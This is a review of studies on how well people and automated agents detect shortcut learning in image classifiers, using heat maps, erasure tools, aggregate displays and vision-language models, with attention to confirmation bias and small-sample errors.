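Almost half the students had thought of snow before they saw any explanation, although all of them had other ideas too. The figure rose to 93% after they saw the explanations. No group answered twice without explanations, so some of the increase may have come from looking at the same ten photographs again. The experiment also didn't include a classifier that didn't rely on snow, so nobody knows how many students would have blamed snow wrongly.

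*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) tested the idea again with a control group and 242 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks. Participants studied five photographs with the model's answers, then predicted its answers to seven new ones without any explanation on the screen. They did this three times. The model was wrong on half the examples, so participants could not do well just by recognising the animal.

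In the last round, people who had studied only photographs and answers predicted 62.9% of the model's answers. Those who had also seen Grad-CAM maps predicted 84.1%, and those who had seen occlusion maps predicted 78.1%. Occlusion maps are made with Zeiler and Fergus's sliding-square method, an automated version of painting. So lay users could learn something useful about a background shortcut from many erasures when software chose the areas and displayed the results together.

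The benefit depended on the task. In a second experiment, participants predicted how a model classified leaves from two plant families that are hard to tell apart by shape. Several heat maps helped, but Grad-CAM and occlusion gave no statistically significant improvement. In a third experiment, the model was a standard ResNet-50 that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. None of the six explanation methods helped, and people who saw occlusion maps correctly predicted 55.1% of the model's answers in the last round, compared with 58.8% for people who saw none.

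One group in each experiment saw a map unrelated to the model, which showed only the eye-catching areas of the image. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a later account of the same research, concludes that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The results support this for the huskies and the foxes, but on the leaves this group did slightly better than people without explanations.

Predicting a model's answers and describing its fault are different tasks. In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) gave people with machine-learning experience two models that were supposed to detect trains and buses. One had learned from wrongly labelled pictures and detected cars, vans and trucks instead. Some participants saw an artificial "oracle" heat map, designed to point to the right answer as clearly as possible.

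The oracle helped people describe the fault. Of those who saw the oracle, 41.7% mentioned the false answers on cars or other vehicles, compared with 16.7% of people without explanations. But it did not significantly improve how often people chose the better model for individual pictures, which rose from 67.8% to between 72.2% and 75.6%. The sample may have been too small to detect a modest benefit.

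In another task, participants saw a photograph before and after software blurred a random region, and predicted whether the blurring would change the model's answer. Blurring almost never turned a "no train or bus" answer into a "yes". Among people who saw no heat maps, 83.3% described this pattern, but only 12.5% of those who saw ordinary heat maps did. Some people with ordinary heat maps proposed elaborate rules about camera angles or streaks of colour instead. The maps seem to have drawn their attention to details of individual pictures and away from the simple pattern across all of them.

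### Starting from the model's mistakes

A display can help people by sorting the evidence without explaining it. In *Clarify*, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2024) showed 26 non-experts pictures of one class at a time, with the model's correct answers on the left and its mistakes on the right. Participants completed the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ____ in it". The software then used another model to sort the pictures by that phrase and scored how well the phrase separated the mistakes from the correct answers. Participants could use the score to revise their phrase.

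One classifier sorted birds into waterbirds and landbirds, relying partly on whether the background was water or land. The other detected blond hair in photographs of celebrities and did badly on blond men. Participants spent an average of 2.7 minutes on each classifier. Many wrote "forest", "trees" or "water" for the bird classifier and "men" for the hair classifier, which are close to the known shortcuts. Some also noticed that the hair classifier did poorly on very light and dark shades of blond, which the researchers had not known.

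The researchers measured success by retraining the model with each phrase and testing it on the group of pictures where it did worst, such as landbirds on water. With each person's most useful phrase, accuracy on this group averaged 69.8% for the birds, compared with 63.4% for ordinary training. For blond hair it was about 84%, compared with 65.8% for the best of the ordinary training methods. But accuracy over all the bird pictures fell from 96.0% to 84.1%.

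These figures do not measure how often people identified a shortcut. The researchers chose each person's best phrase after seeing the results of retraining. The chosen phrases included "red" and "smiles", so a phrase could help without naming a shortcut. People also tried "flightless birds", "teeth" and "sunglasses", some of which were probably steps towards a better answer. But the study had no sound model for comparison, so it cannot show how often people would have reported a fault that did not exist.

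The display also needs examples of the model's mistakes. Lee and colleagues used image collections that include exceptions, such as landbirds on water, but an ordinary test set may contain very few of them.

Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, planted some faults that caused errors and some that did not, and found that people looked mainly for those that did. Their classifier recognised ten species of bird. All its training pictures of gila woodpeckers contained a cactus, but some test pictures did not, so relying on the cactus produced visible mistakes. The classifier had also learned to recognise hooded mergansers by the water around them, and this shortcut led to correct answers because the test pictures had water too.

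Eighteen practitioners with machine learning experience each had an hour with an elaborate set of tools. They could see a table of the model's errors, heat maps, and lists of features such as "cactus" with figures for how often the model used them, and they could search for pictures that contained a feature. Two thirds of them found faults. The average was 3.5 faults, and some experienced participants found seven. A fault counted fully only if the participant also proposed a sensible correction.

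Participants did not think of shortcuts behind correct answers unless the researchers nudged them. Some found one by accident while investigating an error. Others spotted "water" or "branch" in the lists of features and realised these were strange ways to recognise a bird. The researchers let people explore freely and then raised four specific failures, so the average of 3.5 faults includes some found with help.

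Participants who had built at most one vision model generally found fewer faults, and those among them who found none or one did not know where to begin. Three of the most experienced participants also found fewer than two, because they did not want to examine the model's features at all. Others formed a wrong idea from very few pictures and didn't check it further, and one became convinced that the classifier relied on colour for most species. All the participants had much more training than the lay users the painting tools are meant for.

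### Why the results differ

| Study | What participants knew beforehand | Cue | Sound model for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixt and colleagues | A list of five properties to judge | Slight colour bias, among other cues | No |
| Black border | The exact cue | Thick border | Yes |
| Adebayo and colleagues | The possible shortcuts, or nothing | Visible marks or a background blur | Yes |
| Huskies and wolves | Nothing about the cue | Snow behind the animal | No |
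| Lee and colleagues | Which pictures the model got wrong | Type of background, or gender | No |
| Balayn and colleagues | That the model might need improvement | Cactus, water and colours | No |

Prior knowledge accounts for part of the disagreement. Even a neutral list of possible cues helps, because a participant who has to mark "colour" as relevant or irrelevant must consider colour. Sixt's participants had such a list and still missed the bias about 40% of the time with the grid. People who had to think of the cue themselves, as users of a painting tool do, would probably have missed it more often.

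The number of cues a classifier uses also matters. The husky classifier had one rule that explained all ten answers, including both mistakes, so a student who thought of snow could check that idea against every photograph. The block-animal classifier combined legs, colour and shape. Its strongest cue was legitimate and explained most answers, so participants had little left to explain with colour. Most classifiers trained on ordinary photographs are probably more like the block-animal classifier, since they combine many cues. Explanations did not help at all in the fox example, which used such a classifier.

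Finally, some cues are much easier to see than others. Snow that fills half a photograph or a thick border around it is visible in a single picture, but people can notice a slightly uneven mixture of red and blue animals only by looking at many. A planted shortcut can be obvious because it looks artificial. Sixt and colleagues decided against using an existing collection of pictures of dogs pasted onto bamboo forests because people would easily suspect the background. People may also blame a conspicuous cue that the model ignores. In the border study, they did so at least 27% of the time, whichever explanation they saw, so a high hit rate for such a mark does not by itself show that people can tell which models use it.

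These differences usually occur together. The husky experiment had an obvious cue, a single rule and trained participants, while the block-animal study had a faint cue, several rules and lay users. Only Adebayo and colleagues assigned prior knowledge at random, and no study varied the number of cues or their visibility while keeping the participants and the task the same. These studies therefore cannot show how much each difference contributed.

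## Where do users' inferences about the model go wrong?

A user can misread a score, or read it correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion. A tool could clearly list every result the user has collected and calculate the differences between scores. This would correct a misremembered score, but it would not help a user who never made the edit that could have exposed the shortcut, or who trusts a pattern in three photographs as much as one in thousands.

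### Tests that cannot fail

Yun's instructions have users paint over whatever they think is unimportant, so someone who assumes that a classifier recognises cows by their bodies will paint over the grass. Suppose there are two classifiers, one that uses only the cow and one for which either the cow or the grass is enough. With the same invented formulas as before, their confidence scores for "cow" are:

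| What the user paints over | Uses only the cow | Cow or grass is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| The grass | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| The cow | 0.12 | 0.98 |
| Both | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Painting over the grass leaves both classifiers' scores at 0.98, so the user can't tell which classifier this is. Painting over everything doesn't distinguish them either. To do that, the user has to hide the cow and leave the grass. Yun's steps let users repaint the picture as they like but don't prompt them to make this edit, and Yun didn't include it in the soccer ball trial.

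Users who follow the instruction can find some shortcuts. If a classifier used only the grass, painting over the grass would immediately lower the score to 0.12. But they will miss a shortcut that the classifier uses alongside the proper cue.

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, designed an experiment in which this way of testing would almost certainly mislead people. He told 29 psychology undergraduates that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. After each set they heard whether it fitted. The rule was that the numbers increase. A student who suspected "numbers going up by two" might try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, and would hear "yes" every time, because all such sets increase.

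Six students gave the correct rule at their first announcement, 22 gave a wrong one, and one never announced a rule. The successful students had tried 8.0 sets on average before announcing, and the others 3.7. Wason also divided the number of sets that conflicted with a student's stated reasons by the number that agreed with them. This ratio averaged 1.79 for the successful students and 0.24 for the others. After Wason had rejected a rule, the student's next set still fitted it in more than half the cases, and three students kept announcing the same rule in different words.

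If the student wrongly suspects the rule is "numbers going up by two", they need a set that breaks that rule and still gets a "yes", such as 2, 4, 7. The set 6, 4, 2 also breaks it but gets a "no", as the suspected rule predicts, so the answer doesn't expose the mistake. For the cow classifiers, the equivalent of 2, 4, 7 is a picture without a cow that still scores high.

The students could read the answers easily and had nothing to remember, because a record sheet kept all their earlier sets, reasons and results in view. Hutchins and colleagues could still call the semantic distance long, since "this set fits" is far from "my rule is right". But the readings from their water tank contained the answer, whereas a student who has tried only sets that go up by two has not collected the evidence needed to judge the rule.

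### When positive testing is sensible

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, call this behaviour positive testing and object to calling it a bias towards confirmation. Positive testing means examining cases that should have the property if the suspected rule is right. It can show that the suspected rule is wrong. For example, if the true rule were "three even numbers", a student who suspected "numbers going up by two" could try 1, 3, 5, hear "no" and drop the idea. In Wason's task positive tests could not do this, because every set that fitted the suspected rule also fitted the true one. Nor can they do it for a user who suspects that the classifier that accepts either cue relies on the cow, because it labels every picture with a cow "cow".

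Positive tests are often the better choice when the property is rare. Let $q$ be the share of all cases that have the property, and assume that the suspected rule picks out a share of the same size. If $e_+$ is the chance that a positive test contradicts the rule, and $e_-$ is the chance that a negative test does, then

$$e_+ = e_- \times \frac{1-q}{q}$$

Suppose a classifier labels 100 of 10,000 photographs "cow", and 100 photographs contain a cow, but only 80 are in both groups. Of the 100 photographs with a cow, 20 have another label. Of the 9,900 without a cow, 20 are labelled "cow", or about one in 500. Opening a photograph with a cow (the positive test) is therefore 99 times as likely to turn up a contradiction as opening one without.

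Klayman and Ha also describe a search that starts from the outcome. A user could open the 100 photographs that the classifier labelled "cow" and look for any without a cow. This would find the same 20 exceptions as searching the 9,900, but one in five of the photographs opened would be an exception.

The argument from rarity is weaker when users can erase parts of an image, because they can start from a photograph the classifier labels "cow" and remove the cow. The remaining meadow is much more likely to expose a grass shortcut than a random photograph without a cow, such as one of a kitchen. Klayman and Ha themselves recommend testing the cases most likely to prove the rule wrong.

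The wording of a task can also change how people test. Klayman and Ha cite a 1980 experiment by Tweney and colleagues that used Wason's rule but called the sets that fitted it "DAX" and all the others "MED". Participants made even fewer negative tests than usual, but they treated the two names as two rules to discover and tested each one positively. They succeeded much more often. Yun's instructions, in contrast, direct users' attention only to what they think is unimportant.

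### Searching for hypotheses and for experiments

Users can only test for shortcuts they suspect. *Developmental Differences in Scientific Discovery Processes* (Dunbar and Klahr, 1988) describes discovery as two connected searches, one through possible hypotheses and the other through possible experiments. In the study, adults and children learned to program a robot tank called BigTrak, then tried to work out what an unfamiliar function did. Nineteen of the 20 adults succeeded, but only two of the 22 children did, partly because the children stayed with one type of explanation and did not check new ideas against earlier results.

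The adults got their hypotheses either from memory or by generalising from what the robot did. In a second study, ten adults listed every hypothesis they could think of before running any experiments. Those who had not listed the correct rule discovered it only by generalising from results. A user who has never heard of watermark shortcuts likewise depends on a surprising result to discover one. Painting over whatever seems irrelevant will not produce such a result if the horse alone is enough for the label.

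The adults' success shows that people can discover an unknown mechanism by experiment. They had practised with the device, and it carried out a whole program in front of them, so a single run could reveal a pattern. A probe of a classifier returns only a label and a score, and the gulf of evaluation helps explain why this should make a classifier harder to investigate.

Dunbar and Klahr also summarise a 1980 study by Tschirgi on how people test a suspected cause. After a bad outcome, people tended to change only that cause, which is a proper test. After a good one, they tended to keep it and change everything else, and adults made this mistake as often as children. Users follow the same pattern when they see a correct label, which is a good outcome, and keep the object while painting over the rest. The tendency may also help explain why the practitioners studied by Balayn and colleagues looked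 for causes of errors but rarely thought of shortcuts behind correct answers.

### Generalising from one image

Even a well-chosen edit tests only one photograph. In *EXSUM*, Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022) measured how wrong a conclusion from one example can be, using a model that judges whether a sentence is positive or negative. For one sentence, an automatic method called SHAP gave "memorable" an importance score of 0.48 and "for" a score of −0.02. Someone who sees only these scores may overgeneralize and conclude that the model gives great weight to very positive words and ignores small grammatical ones.

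Zhou and colleagues turned both conclusions into rules and tested them on many sentences. The rule that words more positive than "memorable" have an importance between 0.48 and 1 held 3.1% of the time. The rule that grammatical words have an importance between −0.05 and 0.05 held 64% of the time, so more than a third of these words had a noticeable effect.

The 3.1% figure is low partly because the first rule is so strict. Only about 0.2% of words have an importance as high as that of "memorable", so a rule that sets this importance as the minimum was bound to fail for most words. With a range of −0.01 to 1, the rule held 90% of the time, but it then meant little more than that positive words seldom count against a positive answer. A person would probably have made a vaguer claim than the strict rule, but someone who keeps erasing regions until the score drops sharply is also picking out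 an extreme case.

Zhou and colleagues had no participants, so their figures show how wrong such a conclusion can be, but not how often people draw one. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, by Xuan, Small and colleagues, cites a study by Chromik and colleagues in which users did draw conclusions about a whole model from explanations of single cases.

A rough calculation shows how little a few photographs can rule out. Suppose a user covers the grass in $n$ randomly chosen photographs of cows and the label never changes. At the usual 95% level, the grass could still decide the label in a share of all cow photographs as large as

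$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

This is 95% after one photograph, 26% after ten and 10% after thirty. Zhou and colleagues consider people who inspect one, ten or thirty examples, and describe thirty as cumbersome to inspect by hand.

The account of the gulfs partly explains this error. A tool that displayed results for many photographs would save users the work of collecting and averaging them. But the account doesn't explain why someone would think one photograph was enough. The second of the five predictions left open whether people would generalise too quickly or too reluctantly, and the study by Chromik and colleagues suggests that they generalise too quickly.

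### Assuming that the model sees as people do

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, propose that people start by expecting an AI to make the same decisions as they would. When they see a heat map, they compare it with the explanation they would have given themselves. The theory models this comparison with a law proposed by the psychologist Roger Shepard, which holds that people's tendency to treat two things alike falls off exponentially as the things become less similar:

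$$g(d) = e^{-kd}$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the two things in a mental space of similarity, and $k$ sets how quickly the tendency fades as $d$ grows. A heat map close to the one a person would have drawn therefore counts for much more than one that differs moderately. In a preregistered image-classification study by Yang and colleagues, the theory closely matched participants' predictions of the AI's answers.

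They tested heat maps, not erasure, so applying their findings to painting tools is an extension. A user who recognises horses by their heads and legs will probably expect the classifier to do the same, and will take a high score for the horse alone as confirmation. It is reasonable to expect an accurate classifier to agree with people about the labels of most photographs, but much less safe to expect it to rely on the same features. When Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture, people nearly always classified them by shape, while ResNet-50 usually classified them by texture.

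The assumption also affects where people paint. They will tend to erase the objects they recognise, so they may never test a cue that looks meaningless to them.

Norman's idea of the system image partly explains this. A painting tool shows an ordinary photograph and an English word, and nothing on the screen suggests that the classifier processes a grid of numbers. However, Yang and colleagues' theory holds that before people see any explanation, they already expect a model to agree with them, so clearer scores would not remove that expectation.

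### Do early results distort later ones?

Users see results one after another, so the first ones might influence how they judge the rest. Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues, in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction*, describe two earlier studies with partly conflicting results. In a 2021 study by Nourani and colleagues, people who first saw a system make correct decisions relied on it too much, while those who first saw errors underestimated it. A 2020 study by Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan found no effect of order across several sessions.

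Pesenti and colleagues presented two larger experiments at the AAAI conference in 2026. Participants believed they were correcting a face detector, but the detector was fictitious. Each trial showed a heavily blurred photograph with a box around the region that had supposedly led the detector to find a face. Participants had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it onto the face.

In the first experiment, 359 people each judged 40 images. The detector's box was correct in 60% of the images, and the errors came at different times for different groups. Accuracy was the share of the true face area that the participant's box covered, and agreement was the share of the detector's box that it covered.

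| | Errors mostly early | Errors evenly spread | Errors mostly late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct boxes, first half then second half | 40%, 80% | 60%, 60% | 80%, 40% |
| Participants' accuracy | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Agreement with wrong boxes, easy images | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Agreement with wrong boxes, difficult images | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Rating of the detector's accuracy and trustworthiness, out of 7 | 3.06 | 3.11 | 3.13 |

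People who saw most of the errors early agreed slightly less with wrong boxes on difficult images. This was the only clear effect of order. The ratings did not differ significantly (p = .909), so the participants seem to have been unaware of this effect.

In the second experiment, 354 people completed two sessions of 40 images and believed that the researchers had updated the detector in between. In the first session, 40%, 60% or 80% of the boxes were correct, depending on the group. The second session was the same for everyone. Agreement in that session was 0.63, 0.62 and 0.61 in the three groups, with no significant effect of order, and the ratings again did not differ significantly (p = .821). Accuracy on wrong boxes ranged from 0.68 to 0.70 across the groups, a slight variation that Pesenti and colleagues think may be noise.

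Each experiment had about an 82% chance of detecting a small-to-medium effect, so a large effect is unlikely in this task. But participants could judge each box separately by looking for a face, whereas someone searching for a shortcut has to combine many results into one belief, so a first impression has more chance to persist. In Wason's experiment, 18 of the 22 students whose first rule was wrong announced a rule that included their reason for choosing their first set. This is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison, since the students may have kept their first idea only because nothing they tried contradicted it.

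Even a user with no such bias can be misled by the order of edits when scores saturate near 1.

### Reading confidence as importance

Xuan and colleagues separate misreading a display from drawing conclusions that go beyond it. They showed 200 people, 79% of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning, explanations of models that predict disease risk from measurements such as glucose and body mass index. For each explanation, participants judged one statement about something it showed and another about something it left out, answering "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The correct answer for the second statement was always "cannot infer".

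| Explanation | Correct about what it showed |
|---|---|
| Map of how the prediction changes as two measurements vary | 85% |
| Bar chart of each measurement's importance | 68% |
| Sentence giving a small change that would alter the prediction | 53% |
| The model itself, as an equation or a decision tree | 50% |

These results fit the account of the gulfs fairly well. A reader can look up a prediction on the map, but has to work it out from the equation or the tree.

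The map is also the closest of the four to a painting tool, because it shows what happens to one case when some of the inputs change. One statement claimed that the two measurements on the map were the most influential of all seven. Nobody could tell this from the map, because the software had chosen the two at random from those with any influence and kept the other five fixed. On statements about missing information, people did best with the sentence about a small change, at 39% correct, and significantly worse with the map. Guessing among three answers would give 33%. Some people may avoid "cannot infer" because it feels like failing to answer, so the figures may overstate the problem.

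A user of a painting tool can make the same mistake. If covering a horse's ears lowers the score by 0.20, the ears affected that score, but the user can't tell whether they are the most important part without comparing them with the saddle, the fence and the watermark. The score that remains after an edit is no better a measure of importance. A score of 0.98 with only the cow visible does not mean that the cow supplies 98% of the decision, because one of the two cow classifiers also gives 0.98 to the empty meadow.

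The account by Hutchins and colleagues implies that users cannot get an answer the display does not express, but many of Xuan's participants believed they had got such an answer. Participants who were better at reading what the explanations showed were not significantly better at noticing what was missing (p = .10).

Xuan and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that easily understood explanations are more likely to mislead. On missing information, the map and the bar chart did worse than the sentence about a small change, but not significantly worse than the equation or the tree, which people found hardest to read.

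### Feeling that one understands

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people feel they understand something much more deeply than they do. Xuan and colleagues looked for signs of it by asking participants to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Confidence averaged 72 for statements about what an explanation showed and 67 for statements about what it left out, although participants usually got the second kind wrong.

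With the bar chart and with the model itself, people who answered wrongly about missing information were significantly more confident than those who correctly chose "cannot infer". The difference was not significant for the map, so the evidence is weaker for the display that most resembles a painting tool.

The older experiments found more extreme overconfidence. Wason asked students to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident, yet 22 of the 28 first announcements were wrong. In the BigTrak study, 14 children were certain they had discovered how the function worked, and at least 12 of them were mistaken. Wason's students were told when their rule was wrong and could try again, but a person painting over photographs gets no such correction, because the tool responds to edits and not to the user's beliefs about the model.

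The fifth prediction was that a sense of direct contact with the model would make people too confident. Overconfidence also occurs without direct manipulation, since Wason's students were overconfident after writing numbers on paper and Xuan's participants were overconfident after looking at static displays. To find out whether painting adds to it, researchers could let one group paint and show a second group recordings of the same edits and scores. Both groups would have the same evidence, so any extra confidence among the painters would come from having made the edits themselves.

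## Do better displays and tools help?

If users misjudge a classifier because the screen leaves them too much to work out, they should do better when the screen shows the answer. Redesigning the display is therefore a way to test the theory. According to Hutchins and colleagues, there are only two basic ways to shorten a semantic distance. The designer can bring the system's terms closer to the user's, or the user can learn to think in the system's terms. A lay user may open a painting tool only once, so the designer has to do most of the adapting.

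### Why three photographs are too few

Suppose erasing the background changes a classifier's answer for 40% of the pictures in a class. A user who tries three of them at random has a probability of $0.6^3 \approx 0.22$ of seeing no change. More than one user in five would conclude that the background does not matter, even if they masked it perfectly and read every score correctly. Users would need to try many more pictures to find rarer effects.

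| Share of pictures in which the edit matters | Chance of no effect in 3 pictures | Chance of no effect in 10 pictures | Pictures needed to bring this chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 22% | 0.6% | 6 |
| 20% | 51% | 11% | 14 |
| 10% | 73% | 35% | 29 |
| 5% | 86% | 60% | 59 |

Users who do see an effect still can't tell how common it is. In the 40% case, about 35% of users would see the answer change in at least two of their three pictures, and could reasonably think this happens most of the time.

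A tool can make users more likely to see a shortcut by choosing which pictures to show them. Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues (*LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, CVPR 2026) start with the pictures on which the classifier is most confident, because they assume that shortcuts are easy to learn and lead to confident answers. In a collection of knee X-rays where the shortcut was a hospital tag, 56% of the pictures they selected this way contained the tag, compared with 25% of a random selection. At those rates, three random pictures would include at least one tag about 58% of the time, and three confident ones about 91% of the time. But saturation is also worst in confident pictures, so a painting tool that started with them would need to display raw scores as well as confidence scores.

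### One edit applied to hundreds of pictures

A more direct remedy is to let software repeat the edit. The user names a cue, such as the background, and a script erases it from 300 pictures and reports the average fall in the score. The 1985 account recommends a script for this kind of repetitive job. The user can no longer point to the cue, because a brush stroke selects pixels in one picture and the script needs a description that works for all 300. Existing software can outline most objects and backgrounds, but an unusual mark may need its own detector.

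The display should also show how much the effect of erasing a region varies between pictures. Suppose erasing the background lowers one classifier's score by 0.50 in 120 of the 300 pictures and has no effect on the rest, while it lowers another's by 0.20 in every picture. The average fall is 0.20 for both. A plot with one dot per picture would show the difference, and the user could open the pictures with the largest falls to see what they have in common.

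For small cues such as tags, the script can also erase a control region of the same size and shape elsewhere in each picture. The useful number is then

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[f(x_{i\setminus C_i}) - f(x_{i\setminus S_i})\right]$$

where $S_i$ is the region with the cue in picture $i$ and $C_i$ is the control region. The original score drops out because both falls start from it. If the average score is 0.85 with the control region erased and 0.60 with the tag erased, $D$ is 0.25. This comparison does not work for a background that fills most of the picture, since there is no equal area left to erase.

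An aggregate display does the subtraction and averaging for users and draws on a larger sample, but it does not help them choose the right edit. With the classifier that accepts either a cow or grass, erasing the grass from 300 pictures gives an average fall of almost zero with hardly any spread, which looks much more convincing than a zero from three pictures. To reveal the shortcut, the display would have to show the opposite edit alongside, with the cow hidden and the grass visible.

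The theory predicts that an average will help users judge how much a model relies on a cue, but this prediction therefore applies only to cues they have already named. If users still fail to think of the cue, the distance between the display and their goal was only part of the problem. The sorted grid of block animals does not test the prediction, because people had to judge the mixture of colours by eye. Clarify came closer to testing it by scoring each person's phrase against many pictures.

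Specialised displays work for fewer cases. A menu offering "background", "watermark" and "text" would work well for those three cues but be useless for a padding artefact. Someone who uses such a menu may also stop considering cues it leaves out.

### Guiding the user's edits

After watching people struggle with six menus of bird parts, Panigrahi and colleagues recommend that tools limit users to one edit at a time and offer fewer choices. They did not test a redesigned tool. Most participants already changed one part at a time, so enforcing that limit would have made little difference to them. The limit would also make redundant cues impossible to find. A tool could start with single edits and then offer to combine any two that had no effect separately.

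Limiting the choices to four menus with two options each gives 16 possible pictures instead of 64, few enough for a user to look at all of them. But whoever picks the menus also decides which shortcuts users can find.

Panigrahi and colleagues suspect that interactive tools could feed confirmation bias, because users might keep editing until the result agrees with what they already believed. A tool could counter this by prompting users to test the opposite hypothesis. After the user covers the grass, it could offer to invert the mask, so that the cow disappears and the grass returns. This takes one click and would reveal a classifier that predicts "cow" from grass alone. The best support for such a prompt so far is indirect. In the version of Wason's number task with two named rules, people tested both rules and succeeded far more often, but they did not have to deal with masks, fills or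 scores.

Letting users paste a cue into other pictures would also help, because it can reveal a tag's effect when saturation hides it in a clear picture of a horse. But users who haven't noticed anything odd about the corner containing the tag have no reason to copy it.

### Pooling many people's findings

Different people try different edits, so a group may find what one person misses. Suppose, as an invented example, that each user has a 30% chance of reporting a real shortcut and a 10% chance of blaming a particular cue that the model ignores. If ten people work independently, there is a 97% chance that at least one reports the shortcut, but also a 65% chance that at least one blames the ignored cue. Requiring at least three of the ten to report the same cue lowers these chances to 62% and 7%.

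Counting how many users report each cue filters out scattered mistakes, but not mistakes that many users share. The lowest false-alarm rate in the border study was 27%. If each of ten users had that chance of blaming the same harmless cue, three or more would blame it in over half of such groups. It would be safer to treat reports as suggestions and have a script test each one on hundreds of pictures. A harmless border would then score close to zero no matter how many people had blamed it.

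### Sorting pictures by what the model attends to

Some systems search for suspicious patterns before the user suggests any. *AttributionScanner* (Xuan, Piazentin Ono and colleagues, 2024) uses Grad-CAM heat maps to group images in which the classifier seems to focus on similar things. Each group appears as a tile with a synthetic image of its shared pattern. When the user marks a group as relying on a proper or a spurious feature, the software uses the similarity between groups to estimate how likely each of the others is to rely on a spurious feature.

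In one case study, a classifier detected grey hair with 98% accuracy. It was always right on several groups of pictures, yet the heat maps for those groups highlighted mouths and eyes. A display like this could therefore help people find shortcuts that are easy to overlook because the answers are correct.

Ten machine-learning experts tried the system. Eight strongly agreed that it helped them validate models, and all were confident in what they had found. The evaluation had no comparison group and did not measure how many of the experts' findings were correct. Their confidence is weak evidence, given how often Grad-CAM misled people in the border study.

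Retraining gives firmer evidence. Using pictures of birds against land or water backgrounds, the researchers added noise to the suspicious regions and retrained the classifier. Its accuracy rose from 85.7% to 89.6% when they used only the groups experts had marked, and to 90.4% when they also used the software's estimates. The experts already knew this collection had a background bias, although they worked as if they did not.

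Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, report much less success with SpRAy, the sorting method that Lapuschkin and colleagues used on the horse pictures. The study mainly compares ways of correcting a biased model. Several of these require knowing which training pictures contain the shortcut, so Delzer and Bender used SpRAy to identify those pictures. They tried it on nine collections with known shortcuts and got usable results for five.

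SpRAy worked best when the shortcut was the brightness of a plain background, and it failed completely when the shortcut was a person's gender. Its worst usable result came from a collection of faces with a watermark that was usually faint on unsmiling faces and bold on smiling ones. Ten of the 500 unsmiling faces had a bold watermark. SpRAy put 30 pictures in this group, but only six (20%) belonged there.

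Even these results depended on human judgement. Automatic grouping almost never worked, so Delzer and Bender drew most of the groups by hand on scatter plots, knowing what they were looking for. They doubt that someone without this knowledge could repeat their results. SpRAy also grouped some tissue images by a black bar and some faces by the colour of the background. The classifiers may have used these cues, but the researchers had no labels to check this against.

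### Putting a shortcut into words

Once software has isolated a region, someone still has to recognise what it contains. Koebler and colleagues use a vision-language model, such as GPT-4o, for this. Their software divides a heat map into clusters. The vision-language model receives the picture, the clusters, the correct label and a short description of the class written by a person, then assesses in writing whether each cluster covers something relevant. Another prompt turns the assessment into a yes or no.

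For the knee X-rays, 87% of the clusters that GPT-4o flagged as irrelevant contained part of a hospital tag. The share was 100% with GPT-5 and 42% with the cheaper GPT-4o-mini. These figures leave out any tags that the model failed to flag, so they are not hit rates. Flagging a tag as irrelevant to arthritis also doesn't show whether the classifier uses it. The heat map has to show that, and the heat maps that Clark and colleagues tested were poor at this.

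The effect of retraining is again more informative. When Koebler and colleagues trained the classifier to ignore the flagged regions, its accuracy on the group where it did worst rose by 16 percentage points with GPT-4o's verdicts and 20 with GPT-5's. In a separate study, 18 people with a data-science background agreed with 88% of the model's selections of irrelevant clusters. Their answers support the model's interpretation of the pictures, but they did not have to find a shortcut themselves.

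### Agents that run the experiments

Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, automate the choice of experiments too. Their agent receives a vision model and a label such as "vase", and then works in a loop:

1. It retrieves the pictures with the highest scores and proposes a cue, such as flowers.
2. It generates new pictures or edits existing ones to test the idea, and revises the idea as the scores come in.
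3. When it reaches a conclusion, a separate language model writes descriptions for two new sets of pictures. Both sets show vases, but only one has flowers.
4. An image generator produces the pictures and the vision model scores them. If the average scores of the two sets are too close, the agent studies the exceptions and starts again.

The agent usually stops after two to four rounds, and after ten at most. It can add a cue as well as remove one, and its conclusions must pass a final test on new pictures. A person using the brush in Yun's prototype could neither add cues nor test conclusions on new pictures. However, every picture in the agent's final test contains a vase, so the test cannot show whether flowers alone would be enough.

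Li and colleagues tested the agent on 130 models with 18 kinds of planted reliance. Each model combines an object detector with a second detector that lowers the score when a chosen attribute is missing. The agent's performance improved as it checked and revised its conclusions, and it beat versions that did not. But these models follow a simple rule, whereas a classifier trained on photographs usually combines many cues. Every model in the benchmark also has a planted reliance, so the results measure whether the agent describes the right one, but not how often it would wrongly report one in a sound model.

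The agent also examined ordinary models. It reported that the encoder CLIP recognises teachers partly by their classrooms, and that a version of YOLOv8 trained for autonomous driving relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. The agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o in the knee study, which suggests that a similar agent would do better with a current model.

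### Changing the model instead of the picture

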